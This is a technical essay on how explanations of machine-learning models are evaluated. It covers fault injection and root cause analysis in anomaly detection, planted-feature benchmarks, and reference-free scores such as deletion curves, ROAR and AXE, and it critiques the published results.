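In fault injection, an engineer deliberately disturbs a system, for example by partly closing a cooling valve in a test plant at noon to see whether the monitoring system detects it. The engineer chose which part to disturb, when and by how much, so the cause is known without a later investigation. An event interval would give only the time of the disturbance.

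The fault the engineer chose caused the alarm only if the alarm would not have gone off without it. In a simulator, researchers can check this by running the simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the fault and once without. They can't repeat exactly the same conditions in a real plant, so there they rely on the timing of the alarm and a long record of normal operation.

### What the detector computes

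A chemical plant or waterworks may record dozens of sensors together. An anomaly detector takes a window of these readings and returns a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit. Most detectors learn from normal operation only, because faults are rare and varied. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large error suggests a fault. Its score is

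Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the reading of sensor j and x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction. The features are the sensors, and an attribution divides the score among them. Engineers usually want it to name the thing they should repair, a task they call root cause analysis.

### A valve, a flow and a temperature

The component that failed, the sensors that then deviated and the sensors that the detector responded to can all be different. Suppose the plant has only two sensors, one for the flow of cooling water and one for the temperature of a tank. Each reading is the distance from normal, in units of the sensor's usual variation. Short dips in flow are common and don't heat the tank, but a stuck valve causes a lasting dip. The detector adds the squares of the two readings and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 15.

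| Moment | Flow | Temperature | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| The valve sticks | −2 | 0 | 4 | no |
| An hour later | −2 | 6 | 40 | yes |

When the alarm sounds, occlusion with normal readings as the baseline attributes 4 points of the score to flow and 36 to temperature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same numbers. These attributions are correct about the detector. Replacing the temperature reading with a normal one would lower the score to 4 and stop the alarm, while replacing the flow reading would leave the score at 36.

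The opposite is true in the plant itself. If a mechanic restored the flow, the tank would cool and the score would return to 0. If someone cooled the tank with ice, the valve would still be stuck. Changing the flow in the plant also changes the temperature, whereas changing one number in the detector's input leaves the others unchanged.

An explainer that ranks temperature first is therefore faithful to the detector but wrong about the cause of the fault. Temperature also meets the data standard, because it carries information about whether there is a fault. It tells the operator why the alarm sounded, but the mechanic needs to know about the valve to fix the fault.

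Trifunov, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution of Multivariate Time Series using Counterfactual Reasoning*, found a similar gap in real data, using hourly readings of wave height, wind speed and air pressure from near the Bahamas in the 2012 hurricane season. Their detector finds the stretch whose readings differ most from the rest. Within that stretch, they replaced one variable at a time with values that fitted its normal behaviour and the surrounding readings, then recomputed the anomaly score.

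During a hurricane, the detector's score was 371. Replacing the wave height lowered it to 248, but replacing the wind speed lowered it only to 350. Ten days earlier the score was 105, and replacing the wave height made no real difference, while replacing wind and pressure together lowered it to 57. Trifunov and colleagues suggest that pressure could be the cause of the hurricane. Waves don't cause hurricanes, so the result for wave height only shows how the detector behaves. The evidence for pressure is weak, because an unusual reading at one place ten days before a storm may have nothing to do with it, and nobody can test the idea by creating a hurricane.

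### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

*ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tests explainers on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark. It uses 33 variables and 14 types of fault, and takes the root variables of each fault mainly from published descriptions of the plant.

Zhuo and colleagues' explainer, ABIGX, is Integrated Gradients with a different baseline. It searches within a limited distance of the faulty readings for the readings with the lowest anomaly score, then integrates the gradient from there to the faulty readings. A variant searches along one variable at a time. They prove that, for a simple linear detector, ABIGX and this variant reproduce two methods engineers already used. One is the contribution plot, which scores each variable by its own squared reconstruction error.

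They tested the explainers on an autoencoder that detects faults and a neural network that classifies them. The table gives the area under the ROC curve and the amount of attribution assigned to the root variables.

| Explainer | Detector: area | Detector: amount | Classifier: area | Classifier: amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.382 | 0.041 | 0.557 | 0.075 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.478 | 0.055 | 0.584 | 0.073 |
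| Gradient | 0.470 | 0.051 | 0.573 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.045 | 0.415 | 0.045 |
| Contribution plot | 0.326 | 0.028 | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | – | 0.400 | 0.037 |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that their methods outperform the others overall. But every area under the curve for the detector is below 0.5, so a random ranking of the variables would have done better on average. The amounts attributed to the root variables are also low. If each attribution adds up to 1, as they appear to, spreading it evenly over all 33 variables would put 2/33, or 0.06, on the root variables of a fault that has two.

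The same explanations described the detector quite well. When the researchers copied readings from a faulty sample into a normal one, starting with the ones ABIGX ranked highest, the anomaly score rose quickly. The area under the curve of the score as readings were copied was 0.922 out of 1, the best of the five explainers. The detector was probably responding more to the effects of faults than to their causes, as in the valve example.

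The lists of root variables may also partly explain the low averages. Fault 14 in the benchmark is a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling water. Its three listed root variables are the cooling flow setting, the temperature of the water as it leaves and the temperature of the reactor. The two temperatures are effects of the fault. Including effects in the list should make the test easier, and ABIGX did rank the listed variables highest for this fault, so the low averages must come from other faults.

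Classifiers have a further problem, which Zhuo and colleagues call fault class smearing. In their toy model, each of N faults shifts a different variable by an amount f. To recognise a fault, the best linear classifier gives that fault's variable a weight of N/(2N − 1) and every other variable a weight of −1/(2N − 1), because a shift there is evidence for a different fault. With 14 faults, the weights are about 0.52 and −0.04. The thirteen small weights add up to 93% of the large one in magnitude, so the gradient assigns almost half of its attribution to variables the fault does not affect.

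Integrated Gradients reduces the smearing because it multiplies each weight by how far its variable has moved. If the fault shifts its variable by five standard deviations, the other thirteen variables together get about 15% as much attribution as the faulty one. Zhuo and colleagues prove that ABIGX does better still in the toy model. They describe the smearing as incorrect, but the gradient correctly shows that the classifier uses those variables. It is wrong only as an explanation of why the classifier chose a fault over normal operation, which is the question they care about.

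The explainers did much better on wafer maps, which show the working and defective chips on a disc of silicon. ABIGX reached an area of 0.839 and put 0.524 of its attribution on the reference pixels. These pixels mark the visible pattern of defects, such as a scratch, rather than the machine that caused it. A classifier that recognises scratches has to use the scratched pixels, so the deviation and the classifier's response largely coincide. The test therefore leaves out the hard part of finding a cause.

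### Comparing a sensor with similar normal periods

Replacing one sensor's readings with an average can create a combination that the plant never produces. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, choose the replacement to fit the other sensors. To score sensor j in a faulty window W, they search the record of normal operation for the K windows in which all the other sensors look most as they do in W. They copy sensor j's readings from each of these into W and average the drop in the anomaly score f:

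φⱼ = (1/K) Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j from a similar normal window) ]

They use K = 3 and windows of 50 time steps. Distances between long windows of many sensors are unreliable, so they first compress each window into a few numbers using either a variational autoencoder (VAE) or UMAP, a method that keeps similar windows close together.

This method should work best when one sensor's readings don't fit the others, as happens when a sensor breaks. It could fail in the valve example. To score the flow, the method would look for normal periods with a similarly high temperature. If the flow was also low in those periods, copying those flow values would change little, and the flow would get a score near zero even though the low flow made the tank heat up.

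Mishra and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. SWaT comes from a small but realistic water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, which ran normally for seven days and under attack for four. The attackers falsified readings and sent false commands to pumps and valves, so the targets of each attack are on record. MSDS comes from a cloud computing system in which scripts triggered the faults, and the test used ten of its variables. Mishra and colleagues don't explain how they turned each attack or script into a list of root sensors. This is easy for an attack on a pump, but a script that overloads a computer could affect several variables at once.

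The score below is the share of root sensors among the three sensors that each method ranks highest. ShaTS is a version of Shapley values for time series. The methods from ε-Diagnosis to AERCA look for causes in the data.

| Method | SWaT | MSDS |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| ε-Diagnosis | 0.125 | 0.266 |
| RCD | 0.000 | 0.573 |
| CIRCA | 0.000 | 0.860 |
| AERCA | 0.290 | 0.908 |
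| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Conditional attribution, VAE | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Conditional attribution, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.956 |

KernelSHAP performed at chance on both datasets. Conditional attribution was clearly better than every other method on SWaT, but only slightly better than ShaTS on MSDS. The share among the top ten is 1.000 for every method on MSDS because that dataset has only ten variables.

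The SWaT results varied widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. Of the 36 attacks with results, the VAE version ranked every root sensor in the top three for 17, some of them for 5 and none for 14. An operator who checked the top three sensors after each alarm would have found nothing to repair in more than a third of cases.

The VAE version's score also depended on the detector, ranging from 0.425 to 0.564 across five detectors that were all good at telling attacks from normal operation. A low score can therefore mean that the detector responded to something other than the attacked sensor. Longer windows lowered the score, from 0.592 for 5 time steps to 0.287 for 500. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a loss of specificity. One possible reason is that a longer window contains more of the effects that follow a fault.

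They also took recordings from an operating blast furnace with over 100 sensors and injected six kinds of fault: spikes, constant offsets, noise, slow drift, readings stuck at a limit, and readings that dropped to zero. They report that the method consistently found the altered sensors, but give examples instead of a score.

The correct explanation for these injected faults is known for certain, because the researchers altered the numbers themselves. They changed a recording rather than the furnace, so nothing downstream changed. The same sensor is therefore the failed part, the one that deviates and probably the one the detector responded to. This is a fair test for broken sensors, but it shows little about a blocked pipe, whose effects would spread to working sensors.

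### Faults in digital circuits

In *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier tests for altering features while ignoring the relationships between them. They instead inject faults into four small digital circuits. Each fault replaces one logic gate with its opposite, for example NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) with AND (1 only when both inputs are 1). They then compute the faulty circuit's outputs for every possible input, so the effects of the fault spread as they would in a real circuit. A case counts as an anomaly if any output differs from the healthy circuit's.

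Although the faulty gate is known to be the cause, the reference explanation is the set of inputs that influence the wrong output. An algorithm finds these inputs by working backwards from that output. At each gate, it identifies the smallest sets of incoming signals that would change the gate's output if flipped, then follows those signals back to the circuit's inputs.

In their example, four inputs are 0 and the researchers have changed a gate from NAND to AND. The algorithm traces the wrong output to the fifth input, which is not faulty and is 0 because someone set it to 0. Replacing the gate would fix the circuit. Changing the input would flip the output but leave it wrong, because the healthy circuit's output would flip too. So the explanation "input five" correctly identifies something the output depends on, but not the part that failed.

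The rule handles redundancy sensibly. In the "a or b" example, it would return both features when both are present. But because it checks one gate at a time, it can also include an input that has no effect. If an input reaches an exclusive-or gate (1 when its two signals differ) along two paths, flipping the signal on either path changes the gate's output, so the rule includes the input. Flipping the input itself, however, flips both signals and leaves the output unchanged.

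Antwarg Friedman and colleagues used a detector built directly from the truth tables, so poor training can't be the cause of a poor explanation. The table shows relevance rank accuracy for KernelSHAP, for a variant called Sampling SHAP and for LIME.

| Circuit | Inputs | KernelSHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.506 |
| 74182 | 9 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.450 |
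| 74283 | 9 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.504 |
| 74181 | 14 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.117 |

Both versions of SHAP missed about a third of the reference inputs on the larger circuits. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues think LIME may have done badly on the largest circuit because that circuit's relationships are complex. LIME also drew its altered values from a normal distribution, which suits temperatures better than zeros and ones.

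### Two faults at once

If an engineer makes the valve stick and breaks a pump on the same afternoon, the reference is still defined, as the set of both faults. Each fault's share of the credit is not defined, because either fault might be enough to trigger the alarm, as in the "a or b" example, and dividing the credit then requires a convention. Running a simulator with each fault alone is also worthwhile, because an engineer can inject a fault that has no effect, such as jamming open a valve that would have stayed open anyway.

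Explainers find two simultaneous faults harder to locate than one. Mishra and colleagues' results imply that at least twelve of the SWaT attacks had more than one root sensor. The VAE version ranked every root sensor in the top three for only one of those twelve, compared with 16 of the other 24. One reason may be that the method judges what is normal from the other sensors, some of which were also under attack.

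Mishra and colleagues propose a score that adds up the shares of attribution on the root sensors that rank in the top three, then divides by the total number of root sensors. With two root sensors, even a perfect explanation can't score above 0.5. Yet they report 0.688 for an attack in which the method found two root sensors, so their calculation must differ from their published formula.

### Feedback loops

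Most plants have controllers. If a controller pumps more cooling water when the tank gets warm, flow affects temperature and temperature affects flow, so neither sensor is causally prior to the other. The correct explanation is still defined as long as the reference is the valve fault, because the engineerаdisturbed the valve from outside the loop and so started the chain of effects.

The cause of a fault may no longer correspond to any one sensor once a controller compensates for it. If the controller opens a second valve to restore the flow, flow and temperature return to normal, and the only unusual reading is the position of the second valve. A faithful explainer would rank that valve first, and the mechanic would check a part that works. An evaluator who chose flow as the reference, because its sensor is nearest to the fault, would expect the explainer to pick a sensor with a normal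 reading. Compensation of this kind might also explain some of the low scores on the Tennessee Eastman faults.

Some faults arise from the loop as a whole. For example, a controller that reacts too strongly, combined with a delay in the pipes, can make the temperature swing up and down. Either weakening the controller or shortening the delay would stop the swings. If an engineer had just changed the controller's setting, that change would be the cause. Otherwise, there is no single correct component, so the reference is undefined.

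### A failed part with no sensor

No sensor measures the stuck valve directly, so an attribution over flow and temperature has no entry for it. The cause is known, but the reference explanation isn't defined until someone chooses which sensors represent the valve. If only flow represents it, the attribution of 4 to flow and 36 to temperature has a relevance mass accuracy of 0.10. If every deviating sensor counts, as in the list for fault 14, the same attribution scores 1.

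It would be better to score how well a diagnostic system identifies the faulty part, since that is the step engineers care about. The system could convert the pattern of attributions into a ranked list of parts, which researchers could compare with the part they disabled. The score would then measure the whole system, not just the explainer.

### Labels written after the event

When a fault occurs naturally, the reference often comes from an operator's report. The fault still has a real cause, so a correct explanation is defined in principle, but the report is only an estimate of that cause. An operator may record the first sensor that looked odd, which in the valve example could be the temperature sensor.

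Experts who see an explanation before they label the cause of a fault can be influenced by it. For the blast furnace, process engineers examined the heatmaps and confirmed that they identified the right groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies. This is weaker evidence than labels written before the engineers saw the heatmaps would have been. A record of repairs is better than either. If the fault disappeared when a mechanic replaced the valve, the repair was close to an experiment on whether the valve was the cause, though it shows much less if the mechanic replaced three parts at once.

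Experts may find it easier to say when something went wrong than why. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of a wood-planing machine, experts marked the periods of abnormal sound. The researchers scored the explanations' overlap with these marks separately from their faithfulness, measured by replacing the sound the explanations highlighted and recording the change in the detector's output. Separate scores are sensible because a detector can raise a correct alarm for the wrong reason. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) found such cases by comparing explanations of an image-based detector with the true location of the defects.

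## Judging explanations without a reference

The German Credit data contain no planted features, no event times and no record of why an applicant was a bad risk. Researchers can still score an explanation of a model trained on such data by altering the input and recording how the model responds. These reference-free scores require only a model and some data, so researchers can use them almost anywhere. Most objections to them concern the alterations to the input.

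### Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N

A deletion curve shows how the model's output changes as features are removed one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and shows how the output changes as the features are put back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

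Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the versions that researchers commonly use for text. For an input of L words,

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the top l words) ]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(only the top l words of x) ]

where both sums run from l = 0 to L. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

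A deletion score assumes that an explanation should report contributions relative to the baseline used for deletion. For example, suppose f = 3a + b, the input is (2, 5) and the baseline is zero. If an explainer ranks a first, deletion takes the output from 11 to 5 to 0, and comprehensiveness is (0 + 6 + 11)/3, or 5.67. Ranking b first gives only 5.33. If b is 7 instead, ranking a first gives 6.33 and ranking b first gives 6.67. The gradient is still (3, 1) and still ranks a first, so it now gets the lower score, although it describes the model's sensitivity correctly.

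These scores depend only on the order of the features. Sensitivity-N, which Ancona and others introduced in 2018, also uses the sizes of the attributions. It removes N randomly chosen features, records the change in output, and adds up the attributions of the removed features. After many repetitions, the score is the correlation between the changes and the sums. For a linear model, contributions measured from the baseline used for removal add up to exactly the change in output each time, so the correlation is 1. When features interact, usually no list of attributions can give a correlation of 1 for every N.

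### Inputs the model has never seen

All of these scores require running the model on altered inputs, such as photographs with a third of the pixels blacked out. The output may therefore change just because the picture is unfamiliar, a problem that FunnyBirds avoids by redrawing the scene.

Smaller alterations don't always help. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines a score called PGI (prediction gap on important features), which is the average change in a model's output when random noise is added to the top-ranked features. In the paper's example, a model outputs 1 if feature X1 is positive, regardless of X2. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2).

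At the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks X1 first should score best. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes X1 negative only about once in 30,000 draws, so PGI is practically zero whichever feature the explanation ranks first. With a standard deviation of 2, the output changes in 16% of draws, but many of the altered points fall outside the clusters. Choosing a suitable amount of noise requires knowing roughly where the model's output changes, which is part of what the explanation should show.

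Rawal and colleagues also argue that such scores favour explainers that alter the input in the same way. Suppose a score measures how well the attribution, read as a linear model, predicts the output on noisy copies of the input. LIME fits a linear model to noisy copies, so if the noise and the measure of error match, it gets the best possible score by definition. As the noise shrinks, the gradient becomes the best-scoring explanation.

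### Removing features and retraining

In 2019 Sara Hooker and others proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator computes an attribution for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each one, and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the explainer gets a good score. The altered images are familiar to the new model because it trained on images altered the same way.

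However, the new model can use features that the original ignored. In the X-ray data where cloudy lungs and a watermark always occur together, suppose the original classifier uses only the watermark. A correct explainer highlights the watermark, the evaluator removes it, and the new classifier learns to use the lungs. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explainer gets the worst possible score.

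Hooker and others reported that many popular explainers did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes much of this to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with large negative scores stay in the image, even though they can be very informative.

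A feature can even get a negative attribution while supporting the predicted class. Suppose a network scores a picture 2 for dog, 0 for wolf and 0 for cat, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, giving dog 0.79. Pointed ears then add 1 to the dog score and 2 to the wolf score. The probability of dog falls to 0.71, so the ears get a negative attribution for "dog". ROAR leaves them in the picture, where a new network can use them to rule out a cat.

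Cai and colleagues propose several repairs. They can rank features by the absolute size of the attribution, so that strongly negative features go too. They can also keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, which tests whether the explainer found enough useful features without requiring it to find all of them. To save computation, they continue training the original model instead of starting again:

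| Procedure | What remains in each image | What the evaluator trains | Result for a good explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | All but the highest-ranked features | A new model | Low accuracy |
| KEAR (keep and retrain) | Only the highest-ranked features | A new model | High accuracy |
| KAFT (keep and fine-tune) | Only the highest-ranked features | The original model | High accuracy |
| KAFT-C | Only the highest-ranked features | The original model's last layer | High accuracy |
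| RAFT-C, by absolute size | All but the features with the largest scores of either sign | The original model's last layer | Low accuracy |

Training only the last layer keeps the evaluation closer to the original model, because the earlier layers can't learn to detect features they previously ignored. KAFT-C uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which Cai and colleagues say makes it 100 times as fast as KEAR.

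On three small image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR when 90% of the pixels were removed. Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first under the procedures that keep the top features.

Cai and colleagues expected this result from the theory behind the explainers, and they take the match as evidence that the repairs work. The evidence is weak because the theory they use to validate the score also recommends Integrated Gradients. They also fill in removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't measure contributions from that baseline. There is no reference explanation to check the new ranking against.

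A bad explanation can also score well despite the repairs. An explainer could rank the left half of the picture first whenever the model outputs "dog" and the right half first whenever it outputs "cat". A model trained on the remaining halves could then tell the classes apart by which half is visible. No ordinary explainer is designed to do this, but the outline of the kept pixels can reveal an object's shape, as the dog-shaped holes did in earlier experiments.

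On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cai and colleagues combined the last two procedures in the table. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed for each procedure and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50, a convolutional network, but only 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer. A version of the method that adds noise along the path from the baseline to the input scored 30 on both networks.

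One reason they suggest is cancellation. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Shapley values are also zero here, because each feature adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second. The zeros correctly divide the total change, which is zero, but they don't help in choosing which features to keep.

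### AXE

Rawal and colleagues wanted a score that avoids both reference explanations and altered inputs. They start from three principles:

- Local contextualization: a score shouldn't always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- Model relativism: a score shouldn't always favour the same explanation for different models.
- On-manifold evaluation: a score shouldn't depend on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the data. ("Manifold" here means the region where realistic inputs lie.)

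Their score, AXE (ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation), tests whether the top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's output from similar cases. For a table of loan applicants, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on every applicant and record its predictions.
2. For one applicant, pick the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
3. Delete all other columns from the table.
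4. Find the k applicants who are most similar on the remaining columns.
5. Predict the model's output for this applicant from its outputs for those k neighbours.
6. Repeat for every applicant, using each one's own top features, and report how often the predictions match the model's.

The evaluator should exclude each applicant from their own neighbours, a step the published algorithm doesn't mention. Otherwise, with k = 1, an applicant could be their own neighbour and simply recover their own prediction. To avoid choosing a single n, the evaluator can compute the score for every n and take the area under the resulting curve.

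In the example with four clusters, an explanation that ranks X1 first selects neighbours that all have a positive X1, so AXE is close to 1. Ranking X2 first selects neighbours from two clusters with opposite outputs, so AXE is close to 0.5. For one diabetes prediction, with n = 4 and k = 5, AXE was 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. With only five neighbours, a single neighbour can change AXE by 0.2, so these scores aren't a sound basis for choosing between explainers.

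### Detecting a hidden bias

The main test of AXE uses an attack that Dylan Slack and others published in 2019. The attacker builds a model that uses race or sex to make decisions about real people but switches to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then reports the harmless feature, called a foil, which hides the bias.

Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets about credit and crime. They wrote explanations by hand instead of running explainers, with a single feature ranked first in each. They then checked whether a score ranked the explanation with the protected feature (race or sex) first above those with a foil first. AXE did so for all ten models. PGI failed for three, and PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features, failed for seven.

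AXE was between 0.955 and 1.000 for the protected feature and between 0.680 and 0.765 for the foils. A large gap is expected because the protected feature alone determined the models' decisions on real people. On one crime dataset, explanations that ranked some other feature first reached 0.793, so an explanation can score fairly high even when its top feature is one the model doesn't use. The test shows that AXE can resist this attack, but it doesn't show how AXE would rank the output of real explainers on a model that uses many features.

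### What AXE assumes about a good explanation

AXE treats an explanation as good if its top features let someone predict what the model will do on realistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues take this reasonable aim from user studies, but it differs from identifying the features that the model uses.

In the X-ray data where the lungs and the watermark always agree, an explanation that names the lungs gets a perfect AXE score even if the classifier uses only the watermark. AXE can also fail to credit a feature the model uses, such as a suppressor variable. If X1 = Y − X2 and f = X1 + X2, X2 alone does not help predict the output, so AXE with n = 1 gives no credit for naming X2, even though f depends on it.

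The January 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies AXE to choosing between equally accurate models. It repeats the results on hidden bias and adds no experiments.

The follow-up criticises comparison with a reference because some agreement scores don't distinguish between some different models. For example, linear models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) have the same feature ranking. This is a fair objection to scores that use only order and sign, but a score that uses magnitudes would separate the two models. References that researchers measure on each model and input, as in FunnyBirds, also satisfy the first two principles.

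AXE can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions on the data. It uses only those predictions, so any given explanation gets the same score for the classifier that uses the lungs and the one that uses the watermark. This follows from the third principle. It is also why the attack fails, since AXE never uses the artificial inputs on which the attacked model behaves differently. But a hospital that plans to stop printing watermarks needs to know how the classifier will behave on future films without them.

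### Testing the scores on a designed network

Where the correct explanation is known, researchers can check whether a reference-free score ranks explainers correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AttributionLab*, using a network whose weights they set by hand. Designing the data alone would not have ensured that the network used the intended features. When they trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, it classified both correctly but used only the objects near the edge.

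Their main network identifies the most common of several colours in an image. It is made of ordinary network units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers, the combination

I>ᵢ(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for "greater than N" from the result for "greater than N − 1" gives a detector for exactly N. A colour consists of a red, a green and a blue number, so the network detects it with

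C = ReLU( I_R + I_G + I_B − 2 )

which is 1 only when all three numbers match. Later layers count the detected pixels of each colour. Pixels of the predicted colour count for the prediction, pixels of the competing colours count against it, and the background counts for nothing. Every pixel within a colour matters equally, so the reference is exact.

Unlike a trained network, a network like this responds sensibly to any input. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second version with extra units that respond to any unplanned colour and feed into the count at random. If an evaluator replaces a pixel with such a colour, the output changes unpredictably, as it might in a trained network.

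They ranked explainers by three reference-free scores and by F1 against the pixels that count for the prediction. F1 combines precision and recall, which they calculated from the sizes of the attributions. The table gives the rank correlation between each reference-free score and F1:

| Score | Network without the extra units | Network with the extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
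| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs clearly made all three scores worse, and the insertion ranking became useless. These inputs can't be the whole problem, because insertion and deletion were only moderately good without them. Part of the mismatch may arise because F1 is higher when an explainer gives every relevant pixel a high score, while insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels. The numbers come from one designed task and a few explainers, so one explainer moving several places in a ranking could change a correlation considerably.

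Later tests on other kinds of data gave similar results. In the drum-counting task, for example, a reference-free score and the event intervals disagreed about SHAP. Rawal and colleagues could also check such scores, because they knew which feature determined their biased models' decisions. PGI and PGU together gave the wrong answer in half of the comparisons.

### Optimising a score directly

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measured the quality of an explanation, one could search for the ranking of words with the best score and would not need LIME or SHAP. Zhou and Shah ran this search for a model that classifies film reviews. The sentences averaged 19 words, which allows about 10¹⁷ rankings, too many to try. They therefore used beam search, building the ranking one word at a time and keeping only the 100 most promising partial rankings.

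The search scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, higher than every standard explainer. LIME was the next best at 0.649. Keeping only one partial ranking during the search still gave 0.697 and took less than a tenth of LIME's time. Some other scores can be maximized without a search. If a score correlates attributions with the effect of deleting single words, occlusion gets the highest score by definition, as it would on FunnyBirds.

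One might expect the optimised rankings to exploit flaws in the score and be poor explanations otherwise. To find out, Zhou and Shah planted words in reviews with random labels and measured precision, the share of planted words among the same number of top-ranked words. The table compares the score on the original task with precision on three of the planted tasks:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Sentence added to one class | Sentence added to both classes | Common words replaced in both classes |
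|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The search did well enough that Zhou and Shah recommend it as an explainer, but its lead on the score didn't carry over to two of these three tasks. The rank correlation between the score and precision, excluding the random ranking, is about 0.5 for the first planted task, −0.1 for the second and 0.6 for the third. The gradient does far worse than the other explainers on the score but beats the search when the sentences are in both classes.

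A high deletion score is good evidence that deleting the highlighted words changes the output, which may be all a user wants to know. But it is poor evidence that a new explainer is more correct than an old one, especially if the new explainer's designers had the score in mind. Zhou and Shah describe definitions and evaluations of explanations as interchangeable, because any score defines an explainer that maximises it, and any explainer defines a score that measures how close an explanation is to its output.

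AXE can be optimised in the same way. For each applicant, an explainer could try every feature and report one for which the applicants with the most similar values lead to the model's prediction. Suppose the model ignores ten features, and each recovers the prediction 60% of the time by chance. If their errors were independent, at least one would recover it for 99.99% of applicants. Real errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but an explainer could still get a high score by naming features the model never uses.

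Scores based on a planted reference are harder to exploit, because the explainer has no access to the answer. Zhou and Shah compare this to grading predictions with labels withheld from the model. Designers can still tune an explainer on one benchmark until it does well there, so the final test should use planted features that they haven't worked with.

### From built tasks to natural ones

Suppose an explainer finds the planted feature in all of twenty built X-ray classifiers. If the twenty were a random sample of some larger group of classifiers, one could be 95% confident that the explainer fails on fewer than 14% of that group. A hospital's own pneumonia classifier doesn't belong to the group, so trusting the explainer there requires further premises:

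1. The reference explanations were correct for the built classifiers.
2. The hospital wants an answer to the question that those references answered.
3. The explainer's settings, such as its baseline, suit the hospital's classifier too.
4. The explainer succeeded because of properties that the hospital's classifier shares.

Careful construction can ensure that the first premise holds, and the hospital can check the second by stating its question. The third is harder to establish. In AttributionLab, Integrated Gradients needed an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass the researchers' test. It failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, which was slightly lighter. The researchers knew that colour because they had designed the network, but nobody knows the corresponding value for a chest X-ray, if there is one.

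The fourth premise is the weakest. A natural classifier may combine hundreds of faint cues, whereas a built one often depends on a single conspicuous feature. Existing results suggest that much smaller differences can change how well an explainer performs. In Zhou and Shah's tests, occlusion found every planted word when each review contained just one, but only 40% of them when the researchers replaced common words throughout the text. Only the kind of planted feature differed between the two tests. Integrated Gradients also scored lower on SwinT than on ResNet50, which suggests that the choice of network matters too, although that score is reference-free.

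Failure on a built task is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define an explainer as faithful for a class of models if its score exceeds a threshold on every model in the class. A single failure therefore disproves faithfulness, which no number of successes can prove. But a failure is evidence against using the explainer on the hospital's classifier only if the cause of the failure is also present there. LIME's errors on strongly curved functions are no reason to distrust it on a nearly linear model.

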